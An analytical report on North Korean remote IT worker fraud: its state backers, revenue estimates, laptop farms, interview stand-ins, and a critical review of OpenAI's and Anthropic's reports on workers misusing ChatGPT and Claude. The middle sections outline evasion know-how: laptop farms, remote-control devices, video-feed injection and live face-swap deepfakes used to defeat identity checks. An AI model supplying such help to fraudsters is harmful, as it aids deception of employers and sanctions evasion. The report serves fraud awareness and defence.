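# North Korean remote IT worker schemes and their use of AI models

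## How the scheme works and where the money goes

North Korea earns foreign currency by placing programmers, whom governments call IT workers, in remote jobs at companies abroad under false identities. An employer may believe it has hired a developer in Texas, but the worker is more likely to be in China or North Korea. The worker belongs to a state-run team and hands over most of the salary. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that suspected or identified workers were using their AI models, ChatGPT and Claude, to get and keep these jobs. The scheme is older than those models, and much of it still depends on people outside North Korea who will lend a name or an address.

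### The workers and the agencies behind them

The workers come out of a selective school system. Pupils move from secondary schools such as Kumsong Academy to three leading universities, which together have about 30,000 students in computing and related subjects. This description comes from the first American advisory on the scheme, the U.S. Department of State, U.S. Department of the Treasury and FBI's *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022). An IT worker abroad earns at least ten times what a North Korean labourer earns in a foreign factory or on a building site, and some bring in more than $300,000 a year.

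Each team has a manager, who must see that everyone in it brings in at least $10,000 a month. The team usually trades under the name of a front company, and the front company belongs to a state body. The fullest public map of those bodies is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The monitoring team is a group of eleven governments that watches over the UN sanctions on North Korea, a job that a UN Panel of Experts did until it disbanded. Some of the pairings it found:

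| State body | Its other business | One of its IT teams |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions Industry Department | Oversees missile and nuclear weapons work | Ryugyong Technology Company (China, Russia) |
| Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry | Runs the nuclear weapons programme day to day | Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation (China) |
| Ministry of National Defense | Sells weapons through its Bureau 53 | Chonsurim Trading Corporation (Laos) |
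| Second Academy of Natural Sciences | Develops missiles and other advanced weapons | Sangsin Trading Corporation (Laos) |
| Office 39 of the ruling party | Raises and manages money for the leadership | Kyonghung Information Technology Exchange Company (China) |

China hosted the most workers abroad in early 2025, with 1,000 to 1,500, compared with 150 to 300 in Russia, a few dozen in Laos and handfuls in several African countries. Another 450 to 1,200 worked from inside North Korea. Conditions can be poor. Kyonghung's fifteen people live in the dormitory of a clothing factory near Dandong, where they build gambling websites. The 2022 advisory warned that North Korean workers overseas face excessive hours, constant surveillance and, in some cases, forced labour.

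### Why they work under false names

In 2017, two UN Security Council resolutions closed the ordinary route for North Koreans to work abroad. Resolution 2375 barred member states from issuing them new work permits without UN approval, and Resolution 2397 required member states to send home, by 22 December 2019, North Koreans earning income on their territory. Sanctions were also cutting off other sources of foreign currency, and the Washington think tank CSIS links North Korea's growing reliance on disguised IT workers to that loss in *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat*. Software work suits a country in this position because code can be sold abroad without a ship or a visa, provided the buyer does not know who wrote it.

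Using a false name probably also raises a worker's pay. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes a contract to send 25 IT workers to a company in Vladivostok, which apparently knew it was hiring North Koreans, at an average of at least $1,200 a month. The team puts the average for workers posted overseas at $10,000 a month. The comparison is rough, since workers in Russia may also freelance under other names, but the gap is very large.

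The UN Panel first reported on the workers in 2019. The United States issued an advisory on 16 May 2022, and South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) issued one with six other agencies on 8 December. The two governments published a joint update in October 2023, which The Asia Business Daily covered in *South Korea-US Joint Alert on North Korean IT Personnel*.

The *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), dated 31 July, gives the current official view. It describes workers who increasingly rely on third parties to open accounts and sit interviews, who use AI to hide their identities, and who threaten employers from the inside by stealing data and cryptocurrency. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the eleven governments behind it: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New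 Zealand and the United Kingdom. The same eleven make up the monitoring team, so the alert should not count as independent confirmation of the team's findings.

### One job, step by step

To get a developer job at an American company, for example, a worker first needs a persona, meaning a false or stolen identity with documents, a work history and online profiles. He can assemble one from real and invented details or buy one. Ukrainian brokers sell packages of verified freelance, networking and payment accounts for $120 to $160, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The team's analysts suspect that workers favour Ukrainian identities because Western employers may want to help Ukrainians.

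The worker then applies through a freelance platform, a staffing firm or the company's own job page. He may list another persona he controls as a reference. Some workers now use a chatbot to write the application or change their face on video. A simpler method, which the FBI warned employers about in a July 2025 notice, is sometimes used instead, where one person passes the interview and another does the job.

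After hiring the worker, the employer posts a company laptop, which has to go to an address in the right country and connect to the internet from there. A facilitator receives the laptop, switches it on and keeps it online at home. Facilitators are people outside North Korea who help the scheme, knowingly or not, by lending identities, attending interviews, receiving equipment or moving money. A home or office that hosts employers' machines in this way is called a laptop farm. Ukrainian brokers have rented offices for this purpose, with more than 50 devices running at once.

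The worker now controls the laptop from abroad, through remote desktop software or a small device that relays its screen and keyboard. The employer's systems show him at the facilitator's address. He does the work, often while holding other jobs. In 2025, Ryugyong's people held jobs at more than eight companies. The scheme depends on continued access to the laptops. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who had supported at least 300 workers, was arrested in Poland in 2024, and some of those workers then lost jobs at two or more American companies because they could no longer reach the laptops.

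The worker's salary goes to a bank or payment-service account in somebody else's name. The account holder takes a cut and forwards the rest. In a Japanese case from 2025, people who had lent a worker their driver's licence and account details kept about 10%. Payment companies have been closing suspect accounts, which has pushed workers towards cryptocurrency, often coins pegged to the dollar. Brokers turn the coins into cash, or North Korean bankers abroad make payments on the workers' behalf. One such banker, Yu Pu Ung in Shenyang, handled nearly $4 million in late 2023 with Chinese bank cards, partly for a worker from the Munitions Industry Department. The money then goes to the parent body, monthly in Kyonghung's case.

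This account combines many cases. *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by the North Korea specialists 38 North, objects that the monitoring team lists laundering techniques without showing how they connect into one financial network. The early steps, which leave traces at employers and platforms, are much better documented than the final steps from broker to ministry.

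### What the state takes

The North Korean government receives an estimated 85 to 90% of what the workers bring in, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a public notice of 13 October. The 2022 advisory had a similar figure, "up to 90 percent", but for the wages of North Koreans working overseas in general.

A worker earns an average of $10,000 a month. By the FBI's estimate, the state gets $8,500 to $9,000 of that, leaving $1,000 to $1,500 for the worker and anyone else who has to be paid. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, however, half ($5,000) goes to the organisation the worker belongs to, at least another 5 to 10% goes to the government, and the worker may keep as little as 5 to 10% ($500 to $1,000). That leaves $3,000 to $4,000 for partners, superiors and others.

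The two sources roughly agree on the worker's share. At the low end, he keeps $6,000 to $12,000 out of $120,000 a year, and he sometimes has to cover other people's shares with his own money. The sources disagree about how much goes to the people between the worker and the state, and neither explains how it calculated its figures. The FBI may count superiors as part of the state, or it may measure the state's share after facilitators have taken their fees.

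### How much money, and how many people

The U.S. Department of the Treasury put the scheme's 2024 revenue at nearly $800 million in *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (12 March 2026). The highest official estimate of the workforce is the UN Panel's 2023 figure of as many as 10,000 people abroad, which NK News reported at the time. Other estimates are much lower.

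| Quantity | Estimate | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | "hundreds of millions of dollars" | South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, December 2022 | Joint advisory of seven agencies |
| Revenue in 2024 | $350 million to $800 million | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, October 2025 | Information from member governments |
| Revenue in 2024 | nearly $800 million | U.S. Department of the Treasury, March 2026 | No method given |
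| Workers in 2021 | 3,000 abroad, 1,000 at home | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | One member government |
| Workers in 2023 | 3,000 to 10,000 abroad | UN Panel of Experts | Panel's own estimate |
| Workers in early 2025 | 1,000 to 2,000 abroad, 450 to 1,200 at home | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | Conservative count, country by country |

The two revenue figures for 2024 may be consistent. The Treasury's figure of $800 million is the top of the monitoring team's range, and the United States belongs to the team, so the Treasury may have quoted the upper end. Citing $800 million alone leaves out the low end of the range, which is less than half as large.

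The headcounts differ partly because the workforce changed. Many workers went home during and after the pandemic, and China sent back groups of North Korean workers throughout 2024. North Korea has also become more able to run teams from its own territory, and a count of workers abroad misses those teams. The headcounts also differ because the monitoring team included only people for whom it had strong evidence. Counting accounts instead of people would give a very different total, since one worker in late 2024 was running at least 12 personas.

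The monitoring team's figures for headcount, wages and revenue seem inconsistent. It counted between 1,450 and 3,200 workers in early 2025, at home and abroad. At $10,000 a month each, they would earn $174 million to $384 million a year, which barely reaches the bottom of the team's revenue range. Reaching the top, $800 million, would take about 6,700 workers at that wage, or 3,200 workers earning $250,000 a year each. There may be many more workers than the team could confirm, the average wage may be too low, the revenue figure may include money other than wages, or the top of the revenue range may be too high. 38 North reads the team's evidence as showing typical earnings of $3,500 to $10,000 a month, which would widen the gap.

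### Whether the money pays for weapons

Governments link the workers' earnings to weapons programs with little qualification. According to the July 2026 alert, the workers earn income to fund nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury describes the whole $800 million as money for weapons of mass destruction. The FBI is more careful, saying that the workers fund the government, "including its nuclear weapons and other military programs".

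The documented link between IT workers' earnings and North Korea's weapons programmes is mostly organisational. Some teams belong to the bodies that run these programmes, such as the ministry in charge of the nuclear programme, and send their earnings to them. The Second Academy, which designs missiles, had a team in Laos that earned it over $2.5 million between mid-2019 and mid-2024.

Ryugyong is the closest thing to a direct case of IT earnings funding weapons procurement. The company fielded IT workers and also tried to buy drone parts in China, including propellers, batteries and cameras. Its people had diagrams of missile guidance circuits. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team concludes only that the IT earnings "likely partially funded" the purchases.

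The team also reports that parent bodies spend the money on domestic building projects and consumer goods as well as on weapons, but does not give proportions. Some parent bodies, such as the Ministry of State Security, do not make weapons. The earnings are also mixed with other money on the way to North Korea. A collaborator in Vietnam converted more than $2 million into cryptocurrency for Amnokgang, a company that runs IT teams and also trades in military technology, and the team traced just under 15% of the money directly to IT work.

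Once a salary enters an agency's budget, it may be impossible to say what it bought. A ministry with income from both programmers and arms sales can use money from either source for any purpose. If the programmers' earnings pay for cement, other money is free for missile parts, so the scheme may still help the weapons programme. The public evidence supports the claim that much of the money reaches organisations that build or sell weapons, but not that all $800 million, or any other stated sum, is spent on weapons. UN sanctions law does not require proof of weapons spending, because the asset freeze covers the listed agencies whatever they spend their money on.

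### Theft and extortion

Some workers also extort their employers. In *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (January 2025), the FBI warned that workers were stealing proprietary data and holding it to ransom. Workers who lost a job used to recommend another of their own personas for the vacancy. Since late October 2024, analysts at the security firm Mandiant have seen more of them threaten to publish a former employer's source code or give it to a competitor. This may be because they suspect the company has worked out who they are and won't hire them again. Some have threatened physical violence to get paid.

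The scheme leaks company data even when nobody plans extortion. The FBI found that most workers have to record their screens so that their superiors can check the day's work, and these recordings include any company data on the screen.

A few have stolen much larger sums. In 2024, developers who were probably North Korean IT workers took $62.5 million in cryptocurrency from Munchables, an online game. They struggled to move the money and showed little skill at laundering it. 38 North takes this as a sign that they were programmers with access to the code rather than members of North Korea's trained hacking units.

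## Getting hired: OpenAI's findings and the job interview

In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned dozens of ChatGPT accounts whose users appeared to be getting remote jobs under false identities. The users had asked ChatGPT for help with almost every step of getting hired.

### The February 2025 accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that the accounts' users generated résumés, online profiles and cover letters for invented applicants, often tailored to one job listing. They created more personas to give the applicants references and refer them for openings. They also wrote social media posts to recruit real people who would host a laptop at home or lend an identity for a background check.

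The applicants appear to have used ChatGPT to answer technical and behavioural questions in interviews. OpenAI did not see them use its speech-to-speech tools, which listen and reply aloud, so the applicants presumably read the answers off a screen.

Once they seemed to have a job, the users had ChatGPT write code and messages to colleagues. They also had it make up excuses for avoiding video calls, logging in from countries the employer had not approved, and working strange hours. OpenAI found some of the accounts' material on LinkedIn, but said it could see only a small part of the whole activity.

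### Automation and contractors in June 2025

Four months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described further campaigns in which users tried to produce résumés in bulk. They ran scripts in a loop, using job descriptions, skill templates and persona profiles to generate résumés with consistent work histories, education and references. They also asked about building tools to track their applications. OpenAI reports "some degree" of automation but does not say how many résumés were produced.

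OpenAI thought there were probably two types of user, core operators and contractors. The core operators worked on the résumé automation, drafted what looked like job adverts for contractors in several parts of the world, and wrote text to recruit Americans to receive company laptops. The contractors used ChatGPT to complete applications and to write what looked like messages to the core operators about their pay and the personas they were using. There were some signs that people in Africa were posing as applicants. Some of the scheme's ChatGPT users may therefore not be North Korean, so the number of banned accounts would not show how many North Koreans were involved.

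The users also asked about remote access. They wanted company laptops to appear to be in the right country, and they asked how to evade the laptops' security software. They got help with small programs that keep a computer awake or move its mouse. They researched private networking services, software that feeds live video into a call, and hardware that captures the picture from one device for use on another. OpenAI said such tools could help someone keep undetected access to a laptop and get around identity checks that rely on a live video meeting. It did not report that anyone had succeeded.

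### Who OpenAI thought they were

OpenAI was cautious both times about who was behind the accounts. In February it called them "potentially used to facilitate a deceptive employment scheme" and said the activity was consistent with methods that Microsoft and Google had attributed to a scheme "potentially connected to North Korea". In June it described behaviour "consistent with activity publicly attributed to IT worker schemes connected to North Korea". In both cases it said it "cannot determine the locations or nationalities" of the people involved.

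The link to North Korea is therefore based on matching methods, which other fraudsters can also use. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025) leaves out much of this caution, although the article says only that the accounts "appear to be tied" to the scheme.

OpenAI's next reports have no IT worker cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers scams, influence operations and an attempt to target US officials. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two Chinese campaigns. Investigators who got inside two suspected North Korean cells, one active until September 2025 and the other in 2026, found both using ChatGPT, so the absence of cases does not mean the workers had given it up.

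### Many applications, few offers

The first of these cells came to light when a member applied for a job at Nisos, an American firm that investigates job applicants and employees for other companies. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) describes a man who applied in June 2025 to be its lead AI architect, working remotely from Florida. His résumé repeated much of the job advert. It also listed tools that did not exist when he claimed to have used them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*. Nisos found three more résumés in the same name, which between them listed two universities and many employers.

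Nisos deliberately hired the applicant and worked with law enforcement to use him as an unwitting source. Its chief executive calls the decision "crazy" in Rubrik's *The Cell* (2026). The company mailed a rigged laptop to the address he gave, and the laptop's camera showed a closet stacked with machines. The closet was part of a laptop farm with roughly 40 devices on its network, about half in active use.

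From there, Nisos studied the rest of the cell. Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* counts 22 operatives who sent at least 166,893 applications between December 2024 and September 2025 and received at least 76 job offers. The cell also took part in more than 21,645 interviews, according to Lagonsin's *North Korea IT fraud cell flooded US firms with 167,000 bids* (2026).

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
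|---|---|---|
| Applications | 166,893 | |
| Interviews | 21,645 | 13% |
| Offers | 76 | 0.35% |

The cell described in Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* received one offer for about every 2,200 applications. Nisos gives 0.35% as the share of applications that led to an offer, but that figure fits only the share of interviews that led to one.

Each operative in the cell Nisos watched sent about 28 applications a day, weekends included, and the cell as a whole averaged about 600 a day. Writing each application individually at that rate would be very hard, and the cell did use résumé generators. Other groups work more slowly. ITPro's *Fake North Korean IT workers are rampant* cites the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, which described a group with at least 22 personas that together applied for up to 60 jobs a day.

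The cell was much better at getting interviews than at passing them. It needed about 285 interviews for each offer. Some of these may have been short screening calls or repeated rounds for the same job, but even at five rounds per job, only about one in 57 of the jobs it interviewed for would have led to an offer. The figures may also be inflated if they come from the dashboard the cell used to track its members' performance, since members would have had a reason to look busy. Still, AI appears to have made it easy to apply for jobs but not to pass the interviews.

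Nisos has high confidence that the cell worked for the North Korean state. It bases this partly on the cell seeking salaries rather than stolen data, which is weak evidence because any employment fraudster wants a salary. The cell's remote-access devices and its VPN, a service that hides where a user is connecting from, also match known North Korean habits. At least three operatives mentioned being in "Tarak", which Nisos takes, with moderate confidence, to mean Taraksan in North Korea. NBC News reported the same totals, but Nisos explains that they came from its own investigation, so NBC's report doesn't independently confirm them.

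### Answers from a chatbot

Nisos interviewed its applicant by video on 24 June 2025. He kept looking away from the camera as he answered, which could have meant he was reading from a script. To test this, the interviewers asked about an invented hurricane, "George", that they said had just hit Florida. He looked at another screen, said "How can I say?" and then reported some minor rain and wind. He had opened other answers with the same phrase when a script could not have helped him, and Nisos concluded that he was stalling while a chatbot wrote his reply.

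The interview alone does not prove that the candidate used AI. People speaking a second language also stall, and a nervous candidate might go along with an interviewer's false claim without AI help. Nisos's later findings make the conclusion much more convincing. Nisos reported that the cell's operatives laid a transparent ChatGPT window over the video call so that they could read the answers while seeming to look at the interviewer. The malware-analysis company ANY.RUN also saw AI interview helpers among the tools of suspected North Korean operators on machines it monitored.

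Some workers use AI to prepare before the interview. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025) describes people in the scheme using AI services for mock interviews by chat and webcam, and Anthropic found workers using Claude to prepare. Members of the Nisos cell also practised their accents with specialised apps.

A chatbot can give a weak programmer a good answer to a technical question or improve a good programmer's English. But the applicant still has to say the answer after a delay, in his own voice and with his own face on the screen. The man who applied to Nisos, for example, looked like a teenager but claimed years of senior experience.

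### Someone else in the interview

To get through interviews, the cell also sent an American as a stand-in for the worker who would do the job. In July 2025 the FBI listed interview stand-ins among the services that facilitators provide to North Korean workers, along with help buying access to AI models.

The cell called its American helpers "natives" and recruited them through Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites, often choosing people short of money. In some interviews a native appeared on camera and spoke while an operative abroad supplied the technical answers through a device that gave him remote control of the native's computer. A native who became the public face of an employee could expect about half the salary. Others got $300 for taking a drug test on a persona's behalf.

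A stand-in can also be a non-American member of the team. The second cell, in north-east China, divides its members into callers, who take the interviews and client meetings, and developers, who do the technical work. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (Hayden McKenzie, 2026) follows one caller, a recruit known as Jasmine, through her first three weeks. McKenzie had persuaded the cell to send an invitation to its two Slack workspaces.

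Jasmine had no technical skills and had never been to an interview. She introduced herself to a colleague as "a new female dev", then learned that she was not a developer. The cell had chosen her for her spoken English. Within days of arriving she had a persona, a quota of online accounts to build and an interview with a client's chief executive. The technical work for that client went to operatives who already had contracts there. She often apologised in a panic and said that she was not "an adult" yet.

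ChatGPT wrote the biography of Jasmine's persona, including a university, a home address and a timed five-minute introduction for interviews. Her cell produced work histories from a fixed prompt that included the rule "No U.S. companies", because an employer in North America would find foreign jobs harder to check. But the users OpenAI described had often claimed jobs at prominent companies. The cell's shared workbook held about 1,200 identities, all of them women born between 1995 and 1998, and a separate sheet had the bank details and identification numbers of three real Americans.

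This is one researcher's account of one cell, but it fits well with what Nisos found. Both cells used chatbots and stand-ins together, and the accounts suggest that the two solve different problems. A chatbot supplies knowledge and wording for the price of a subscription, while a stand-in supplies a plausible face and voice. An American stand-in can also turn up for a drug test. But a stand-in costs much more than a chatbot and may later talk to the police.

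The use of stand-ins seems to be growing. In October 2026 the FBI reported that workers were paying Americans to appear on camera and freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to do job interviews. According to Pindrop, a company that sells tools for detecting fake voices, the July 2026 alert by eleven governments warned that stand-ins may even make contact in person.

### Deepfake interviews

In a deepfake interview, software changes the applicant's face or voice as he speaks. To change a face, the software finds the eyes, nose and mouth in each frame from his camera, draws another person's features over them with the same expression, and sends the result to the video call as if it came from an ordinary webcam. The applicant needs at least one picture of the other face, a computer fast enough to redraw it many times a second, and steady light. Visible errors are most likely when the software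 cannot detect his face clearly, such as when he turns sideways or passes a hand in front of it. A slow computer can also make the lips lag behind the voice. Better software makes these faults rarer, so an interviewer who notices none cannot rule out a deepfake.

There is some evidence that North Korean workers use the technique. The security firm CrowdStrike saw them searching for face-swapping apps and paying premium prices for deepfake services while operations were under way, according to Fortune (2025). CrowdStrike concluded that they "very likely" use live deepfakes in interviews, which could let one person try for the same job several times with different faces. Their use in interviews is a reasonable inference from the searches and purchases that CrowdStrike observed.

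Other evidence is weaker. ITPro's *FBI issues guidance for enterprises* reports that the FBI has told employers to watch for face-swapping in video interviews, but a warning is not a documented case. Security firms' demonstrations of live face swaps show that the trick is possible, not that any worker has used it to get a job. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes workers using AI-made profile photos, but these are much easier to produce than a live deepfake because the forger can keep trying until the picture looks right.

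None of these sources reports how many interviews involve deepfakes. Nisos's summary of its cell's interview methods mentions AI coaching, accent training and remote access, but not face-swapping. Instead, the cell edited the photograph on a driver's licence to match whoever would attend the interview or drug test. The users in OpenAI's February case asked for excuses to avoid video calls, which a worker with a reliable live deepfake would need less. Some workers probably use live deepfakes, but the evidence for chatbots and stand-ins is much stronger, and they are probably more common.

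Most of the firms publishing this evidence also sell services to counter the scheme. Nisos ends its account of the cell by offering its screening service, and tells readers that anyone hiring remote technology workers is a target. This is a reason to be careful with the firms' claims about how widespread or sophisticated the scheme is. Their specific observations deserve more trust, especially those that don't help sell their services, such as the cell's very low success rate.

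### What gave five hired workers away

*Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, by the security firm Huntress, describes five people the firm helped identify in 2026 as likely North Korean workers. All five had already been hired, and some worked outside IT. The clues were mistakes in paperwork and unusual hardware.

In February, a Huntress partner in Australia suspected that three employees who worked in healthcare were North Koreans posing as Chinese. All three connected through Astrill, a VPN that North Korean workers are known to use. Their activity peaked at midnight UTC, which is 9 a.m. in North Korea, but Huntress acknowledges that this is also within working hours in Australia and China.

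The identity documents were more revealing. Two of the three employees had passports issued one day apart and photographed eight minutes apart with the same model of iPhone. Both supposedly lived on the same street, and both seem to have submitted a photo of the back of the same identity card, with the same damage visible. Their Chinese electricity bills contained links to a power company in Arizona, with the words "clutter" and "hassle" garbled as "dlutter" and "hassic". This is strong evidence that one person forged both sets of papers, but the evidence that the forger was working for North Korea is weaker.

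The fourth worker had just joined a financial services company when another security vendor raised the alarm in August. Huntress found that within hours of the employee's laptop reaching a home network, someone had connected it to a PiKVM, a small device that lets a person control a computer over the internet. A few days later, someone plugged in a video capture card, which the laptop treated as a webcam. A simpler explanation than a deepfake, though the card could have carried one, is that a worker abroad needs some way to send his picture to a laptop in America to appear on a call from it, even if he uses his real face. This employee was reluctant to appear on camera, refused to show the room, and had altered the face in a photo taken from a stranger's GitHub profile.

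Huntress then searched its other customers' machines for the same two devices and found the fifth worker, who appeared to have a sales or marketing job and had started 13 days earlier. The identity numbers on the worker's documents were valid, but somebody had replaced the photograph and added the signature digitally. The name and date of birth belonged to a person whose online police mugshot showed a different face. The worker had also installed browser extensions for translating and pronouncing English. A search for these devices would miss workers who used different equipment.

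## Keeping the job: Anthropic's findings on Claude

A worker who gets through the interviews has to write code, answer colleagues and respond to comments on his work every day, usually in English. The most detailed account of how AI helps with this is a case study in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). Anthropic found North Korean workers using Claude at every stage from inventing a persona to finishing tasks for an employer, and concluded that they could not do the jobs without it. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025) also reports workers using AI since 2024, so there is little doubt that they use it, but the claim that they depend on it is more doubtful. If that claim is right, North Korea may no longer need trained programmers to run the scheme.

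### How Anthropic found the accounts

Anthropic found accounts through public reporting on the scheme, then found more through intelligence that partners shared privately. It describes "a large number of accounts" but does not say how many there were, how many people used them, or for how long.

Searches like this usually rely on indicators of compromise, which are traces such as email addresses, IP addresses and domains that investigators have already tied to a group. After banning the accounts, Anthropic improved its tools for collecting and storing these indicators and matching them against activity on Claude. It also shared its findings with the relevant authorities, according to the post it published with the report.

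Matching indicators makes sense because prompts alone reveal little about who wrote them. A request to fix a settings page looks the same whether it comes from a worker in Shenyang or from the developer in Texas he claims to be. But matching may also skew the sample, because Anthropic found workers whose details had already been exposed, or others linked to them, and these may be more careless or less able than the rest.

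Anthropic calls the users "North Korean operatives" and gives no confidence level, whereas OpenAI said it could not determine its users' locations or nationalities. Anthropic's private intelligence may justify the difference, but outsiders cannot check it.

### Four phases, with simulated prompts

Anthropic divides the scheme into four phases. In the first, workers had Claude write career histories and portfolios for their personas and explain cultural references. In the second, they used it to tailor résumés and cover letters, prepare interview answers and get help during coding tests. In the third, after being hired, they used Claude for programming, messages to the team and code reviews, in which colleagues comment on each other's code.

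Anthropic describes no use of Claude in the fourth phase, revenue. It cites the FBI on the scheme's earnings and adds that each worker can now "likely" hold several jobs at once that would have been impossible without AI.

The case study illustrates the phases with prompts that Anthropic labels "simulated". In one, a user asks "how to check go installed?", meaning the programming language Go. In another, a user asks what "^_^" means, and in a third, a user pastes in a remark about the first picnic of the season and asks for an explanation. The examples show what Anthropic means by dependence, but its threat intelligence team wrote them, presumably with real prompts in mind, and does not say how closely they follow the originals or how typical they are.

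### What the workers used Claude for

Anthropic sorts the activity into four kinds of task. Frontend development is building the part of a website or app that people see, and backend development is work on the servers and databases behind it.

| Kind of task | Share of activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend development | 61% | Page components, work in React, Vue and Angular |
| Programming and scripting | 26% | Python scripts, general coding, algorithms |
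| Interview preparation | 10% | Mock interviews, practice answers |
| Backend development | 3% | Server-side code, connections between programs |

Anthropic also says that about 80% of the workers' Claude use was "consistent with active employment". That figure is based on the stage of the scheme, while the table groups use by type of task. A request to build a web page counts as frontend development in the table whether the page is for an employer, a coding test or a fake portfolio.

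The three coding categories add up to 90%, and 80% of use was for current jobs. The ten-point difference could be coding for tests and portfolios, but only if both figures cover the same activity and no interview preparation counts as employment. Anthropic does not say whether the figures cover the same activity, or whether it counted messages, conversations or accounts. If it counted messages, a few heavy users could account for much of the total.

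The table also has no row for inventing personas, writing cover letters or drafting messages to colleagues, although Anthropic describes workers doing all three. The four rows add up to 100%, so Anthropic may have left these uses out or counted them under other categories. Either way, there is no figure for workplace communication, which is half of the dependency claim.

A task's share of Claude use also doesn't measure its share of the work. The 3% for backend development could mean that few workers had backend jobs, or that those who did needed little help.

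### Could they do the job without it?

Anthropic describes the workers' dependence on AI in increasingly strong terms. Its case summary refers to an "apparent dependency". The key findings call it "complete dependency" and say the workers do not appear able to write code, debug problems or communicate professionally without Claude. The accompanying post says they "cannot otherwise write basic code".

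The report says workers were holding jobs at Fortune 500 companies "according to public reporting", but the post presents this, too, as something Anthropic discovered. Anthropic's own data could show somebody working on a company's code, but Anthropic gives no count of employers and no evidence from any of them. It also says the work satisfied employers, again without evidence from them.

A more basic difficulty is that Anthropic sees only the tasks that people send to Claude. A developer who writes most of his code unaided and asks only about unfamiliar tools would still send many elementary questions. In one simulated prompt, the user asks how to check whether Go is installed, as an experienced Java programmer might after joining a team that uses Go. In another, the user asks about running Kafka (which passes data between programs) on Kubernetes (which manages software across many machines),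 and plenty of competent developers would want help with that. A third, in which the user asks what an ordinary database address means, is harder to explain this way, if it reflects a real prompt from somebody employed as a developer.

That last condition matters because the person typing may not have been a developer. In the cell that McKenzie entered, callers with no technical skills worked alongside programmers, and a caller's questions would look like those of a developer who could not code. Anthropic does not say whether each account had only one user.

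The best independent evidence comes from recorded work sessions in Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, which covers the group with 22 personas. Some of it supports Anthropic's findings. Workers pasted interviewers' questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers word for word, even when the answers were wrong. Recorded Future takes this as a sign of poor English, weak technical knowledge or both. There is also evidence that hired workers made custom versions of ChatGPT to help them in their new jobs.

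In another recording, a manager praises a worker's coding but criticises him for missing meetings at the last minute and communicating badly. The recording shows that the work was good enough for that employer. It does not necessarily contradict the idea that the workers could not code, because the manager may have been praising code that ChatGPT wrote.

The recordings also show workers getting help from each other. During a technical meeting, one worker was chatting on Telegram with someone who said it was their birthday and they would be away, so he should look for an easy assignment. Recorded Future infers that this person had been helping him with his job. During the same meeting, another Telegram user asked the worker for urgent help.

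Other investigators describe similar arrangements. For *Smile, You’re on Camera. Part 2*, Eldritch and García (2026) set up a fake cryptocurrency company and hired suspected North Korean workers to watch them. The operation they describe combines interview stand-ins, facilitators and "ghost developers", presumably people who write code for the person the company thinks it hired. Some cells also pay outside freelancers to do the work. In *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters*, Security Alliance found workers recruiting outside collaborators, but could not tell whether this was an organised division of labour or individuals taking on extra roles.

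A worker who cannot finish a task alone may turn to a colleague, a freelancer or a chatbot, and Anthropic can see only the chatbot use. It also cannot see the language help workers get from other tools. Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* describes workers routinely using Google Translate to check English against Korean. Their English may well be poor, but they had a way to cope without Claude.

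If the workers could not function without Claude, some should have struggled at work once Anthropic closed their accounts. Anthropic does not report what happened to their jobs. A worker could also have switched to ChatGPT the same day, so keeping his job would not show that he could manage without AI.

Anthropic's claim is broader than the published evidence supports. The evidence suggests that some workers relied on Claude for routine programming and English, and that a few may have been unable to keep their jobs without it or a similar model. It does not show that this was true of everyone behind the accounts, let alone of North Korean IT workers in general.

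### One worker, several jobs

Anthropic suggests that AI lets each worker hold more jobs, but it did not count how many jobs any worker held before or after starting to use Claude. The suggestion is plausible because writing code is the part of the job that a model can most easily take over.

Recorded Future watched one worker manage at least four identities. In one recorded session, a worker, possibly the same person, had email and Slack open for "Patrick", who was employed at an AI company, while interviewing as "Michael Brown" with a physical therapy technology company. Workers in this group seemed to put new interviews ahead of meetings for jobs they already had, and their managers noticed. Overlapping meetings were a major limit on holding several jobs, because somebody still had to attend each call even though ChatGPT could supply the answers.

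### Has AI removed the need for training?

North Korea's IT workers used to train for years at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University and Kim Chaek University of Technology, so the state could send out only as many as it could train. In the report, Anthropic says this "likely created a bottleneck" that AI has "effectively removed". The qualifications are again missing from the post, which says that AI "has eliminated this constraint".

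This claim is right only if a shortage of trained people was limiting the scheme and North Korea is now placing untrained people in programming jobs, and records of Claude use cannot establish either.

There are some reasons to doubt that programmers were in short supply. North Korea's three leading universities have about three times as many students in computing and related subjects as the highest official estimate of workers abroad. Many graduates will take other jobs, including military hacking, so this does not prove the scheme had enough programmers. But the scheme also needs identities, laptops and employers willing to hire, and a lack of any of these could limit its size. Job offers were scarce for the cell Nisos watched.

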